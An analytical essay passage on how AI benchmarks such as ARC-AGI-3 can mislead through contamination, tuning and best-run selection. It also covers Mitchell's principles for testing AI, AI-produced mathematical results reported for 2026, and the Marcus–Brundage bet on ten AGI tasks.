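When ARC Prize launched the third version, it said that a full score would not prove a system was AGI, and it still held that view after Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Most work isn't like that. Someone planning a school timetable has to deal with teachers who change their minds, and may never learn whether a better timetable existed.

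Chollet's puzzles are meant to expose gaps between people and AI, using tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. A low score shows such a gap. If a model scores high, that particular gap has closed, but others may remain. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent new tasks of this kind. He stated this rule before Astra existed, which counts against any charge that he is moving the goalposts. The rule's real drawback is that it depends on the imagination of the people writing the tests, who might run out of ideas while gaps remain.

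AI has beaten each version of the test faster than the last: the first took about five years, the second a little over a year, and the third six months. Chollet had expected the third to last about a year, depending on how hard companies targeted it. After Astra's release, he said that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected and that its speed would surprise a lot of people. In 2025 he had already cut his estimate of the time left until AGI from about ten years to five, which points to around 2030. ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether AI can produce open-ended innovation and improve itself.

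### How scores become inflated

The simplest way for a score to mislead is contamination, where the test questions appear in the model's training data. A model may also benefit from training on questions that resemble the test. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval", because the model fills in an answer from similar examples without having the general ability the test is meant to measure.

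One check is to test a model on questions written after its training data was collected. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models had already seen the flaws, so it built a new version from 20 flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39% and Sol's to 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits on the run.

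Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new flaws may be harder and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. But the original 100% is weak evidence of how Astra would do on a flaw it had never seen. Astra's lead over Sol also looks larger on the new test.

Another check is to change a question in a way that shouldn't matter. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from researchers at Apple, in which a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, and the size of the kiwis is irrelevant. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* reports that even changing the order of multiple-choice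 answers could affect scores. Both results concern older models, but the method can be used on any model.

Tuning is harder to detect because the model may never have seen a test question. A company can train heavily on one kind of task, or try different settings until the score rises. TNW cites two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call the repeated runs "benchmaxxing". Picking the best run can raise the score considerably even if the company conducts every run honestly. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, the best of six independent runs will score about 66% on average.

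OpenAI reports the highest score from any reasoning-effort setting. Its draft announcement gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches Astra's result at maximum effort, but the published version used the higher result from another setting. The choice of setting matters little here because all six adapter scores were above 96%, but it could determine which of two models with similar scores ranks higher.

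TNW also reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found changes to five figures after publication. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. An evaluation specialist told *Fortune* that such figures routinely change in the last hours before a launch.

Independent testing is the best check on tuning. The evaluator Artificial Analysis scored Astra 61 on its overall index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. OpenAI's announcement includes this result, but much further down the page than the ARC-AGI-3 result.

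### Mitchell's principles and the counting horse

In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. He could apparently also read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. His trainer wasn't cheating, since Hans could answer correctly with the trainer away, and an official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

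The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been using tiny, unconscious changes in the questioner's expression as his cue to stop tapping.

Mitchell tells this story as a warning to people who test AI. In one case, a model seemed good at answering questions about scientific diagrams, until researchers removed the diagrams and found that it could still answer. Something in the wording of the questions was giving the answers away. She proposes six principles, mostly from research on babies and animals:

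1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in anything that behaves a little like a person. A monkey that seems to be smiling may be terrified.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments. A 2007 study suggested that babies prefer a puppet that helps another one up a hill, but later researchers noticed that the climber bounced at the top only when it had been helped. With bouncing in both scenes, the preference disappeared.
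3. Vary the questions. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before, and the models did much worse.
4. Find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Separate performance from competence. A baby who doesn't search for a hidden toy may know that it still exists, but be unable to plan the search.
6. Study the failures and publish negative results. GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unusual string of words, even if the task was otherwise equivalent, which reflects its training in predicting text.

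ARC-AGI-3 does fairly well by these standards. The games are new, ARC Prize studied recordings of Astra's play, and running two harnesses was a control experiment that showed why Astra lost points. It would also be useful to apply the third principle by changing one rule midway through a game Astra had already learned.

Mitchell also complains that AI researchers seldom repeat each other's experiments. Answering the question about babies took 17 years, far longer than any AI model stays in use. It also took a study across 37 laboratories, which found no preference for the helper.

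### Open problems

An open mathematical problem avoids most of these difficulties. Nobody has solved it yet, so the solution can't have leaked into the training data. If someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can also check every step.

Before 2025 began, a forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Each of the seven problems carries a $1 million prize. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast as false, but it was less than a year too early. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra translated it into formal language and verified it.

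For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that nobody had improved in over 80 years.

The results of October and November 2026 are bigger. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying all combinations takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

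OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis in work released on 26 October, with a proof checked in Lean (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n, so no fixed c works. People had posed the problem and built the theory around it, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release.

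The next result is about how fast two large n-by-n grids of numbers, called matrices, can be multiplied. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had reduced this to about n^2.37. OpenAI published a faster method in October, which outside researchers have since proved again themselves. On 24 November it released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, n³ is a trillion steps, n^2.37 is about three billion and n^2.25 is one billion.

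A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, also appeared in November. The hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, had been open since 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how far the primes can stray from their expected spacing.

### Whether models originate anything

These results refute the simplest version of the claim that models produce nothing new. Many computer scientists had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, and many researchers expected the matrix exponent to be 2, so a model that repeated expert opinion would have got both wrong.

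A common reply is that models know everything and search very fast, so they sometimes find a combination that nobody has tried. In a July interview with Mitchell for Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Steven Strogatz suggested this explanation for an AI solution to a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. Mitchell thought he was probably right, and compared the solution to the work of EURISKO, an early program that generated hundreds of ideas, mostly junk, and relied on a person to pick out the good ones. She still called it creative to combine two unexpected things and get something that works.

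Search could plausibly explain a faster algorithm, because it only has to find one that works. It is a less convincing explanation of the proof that no method of multiplying matrices can beat 9/4, because that proof has to cover infinitely many possible methods.

A narrower claim remains, closer to Benson-Tilsen's argument about originality. People chose all of these problems and had known for decades that they were important. Mathematicians distinguish solving problems from building theories, which means inventing the concepts that make new questions possible. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence of problem-solving ability but much weaker evidence of the ability to build theories.

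Companies announce the problems that their models solve but seldom say how many others the models tried, so these announcements also don't show how often models succeed. The success rate matters a great deal for predicting how a model will do on the next problem, but hardly matters for judging whether it can ever do original work, since one clear case is enough.

### From checkable answers to ordinary work

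If models learn general habits of reasoning by practising on problems that a computer can mark, success in mathematics should carry over to work that is harder to mark. A rough test is to compare how much Astra improved over Sol on different benchmarks. The percentages are not comparable across benchmarks, because each designer chooses how hard to make the questions. The last column uses the odds of success, p / (1 − p).

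| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 8.3 |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam (operating a computer) | 53.6% | 59.3% | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 1.1 |

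The gain in mathematics is the largest, but the 8.3 is uncertain. Astra's score matches missing one problem out of 41, and a second miss would have halved the 8.3. The smallest gain is in design, where Astra barely improved and quality is partly a matter of taste.

AutomationBench is the best evidence that progress extends to office work, but Astra still fails on it more often than it succeeds. The improvement may have little to do with mathematics, because OpenAI gave Astra targeted training for professional environments. If each kind of work needs its own training, progress will depend on how quickly companies can produce that training, and will be slowest where nobody can say clearly what a good result is.

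The tests by Artificial Analysis are more discouraging, because Astra got worse at some office tasks despite its historic jump on new puzzles. According to TNW, it gained about 80 Elo points on long pieces of knowledge work, which means it would win about 61% of comparisons with Sol. But it lost about as much on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance, and also did worse at banking support and scientific programming.

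Astra is no longer the newest model. By November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra highest (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). But an overall ranking doesn't show whether the gap between mathematics and office work has narrowed.

Learning from experience is another weak point. In July, before Astra, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles to improve through repeated attempts. Astra's quick learning in ARC-AGI-3 may mean that this has changed, but those games are small, and most of the difficulty is in understanding the rules. A player who understands the rules of a complex board game still has much to learn.

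Mitchell considers it an open question whether success in mathematics will spread to other fields. She points out that little progress followed in other fields after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Astra also writes contracts and software, which clearly weakens the comparison. Still, AGI Society is right to warn against adding up the achievements of different systems. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem is not the one that scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, and it might score higher on that benchmark.

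### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

One proposed test combines checkable tasks with tasks that need human judgment. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

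| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters; do much the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
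| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

Books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. The ten tasks can't go to ten separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed, and each should require no more than about $1 million in computing power and ten person-weeks of effort. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide.

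The judges have not declared any task met. Marcus (2026) put the number solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published on 2 September 2026, the day before Astra's release. After the release, Marcus still knew of none.

That count predates the results of October and November. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis could well qualify as a discovery of the required calibre, especially because Claude found the core algorithm without human input. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science for this purpose.

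Turning proofs into checkable form also looks close, since AI systems now do this for their own major results. But the bet requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. A model that succeeded on 95% of papers would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and one that succeeded on 99% would pass about 82%.

The test is a lopsided measure of AGI because a system could complete fewer than eight tasks and still match most professionals at their own jobs. Hardly anyone could both write a prizewinning book and make a Nobel-calibre discovery. AI can miss two tasks, however, so Brundage would still win if it failed only at the books and the screenplays.

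In that case the bet might be decided by an ordinary task, such as writing an obituary without inventing facts. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from Sol's 92%.
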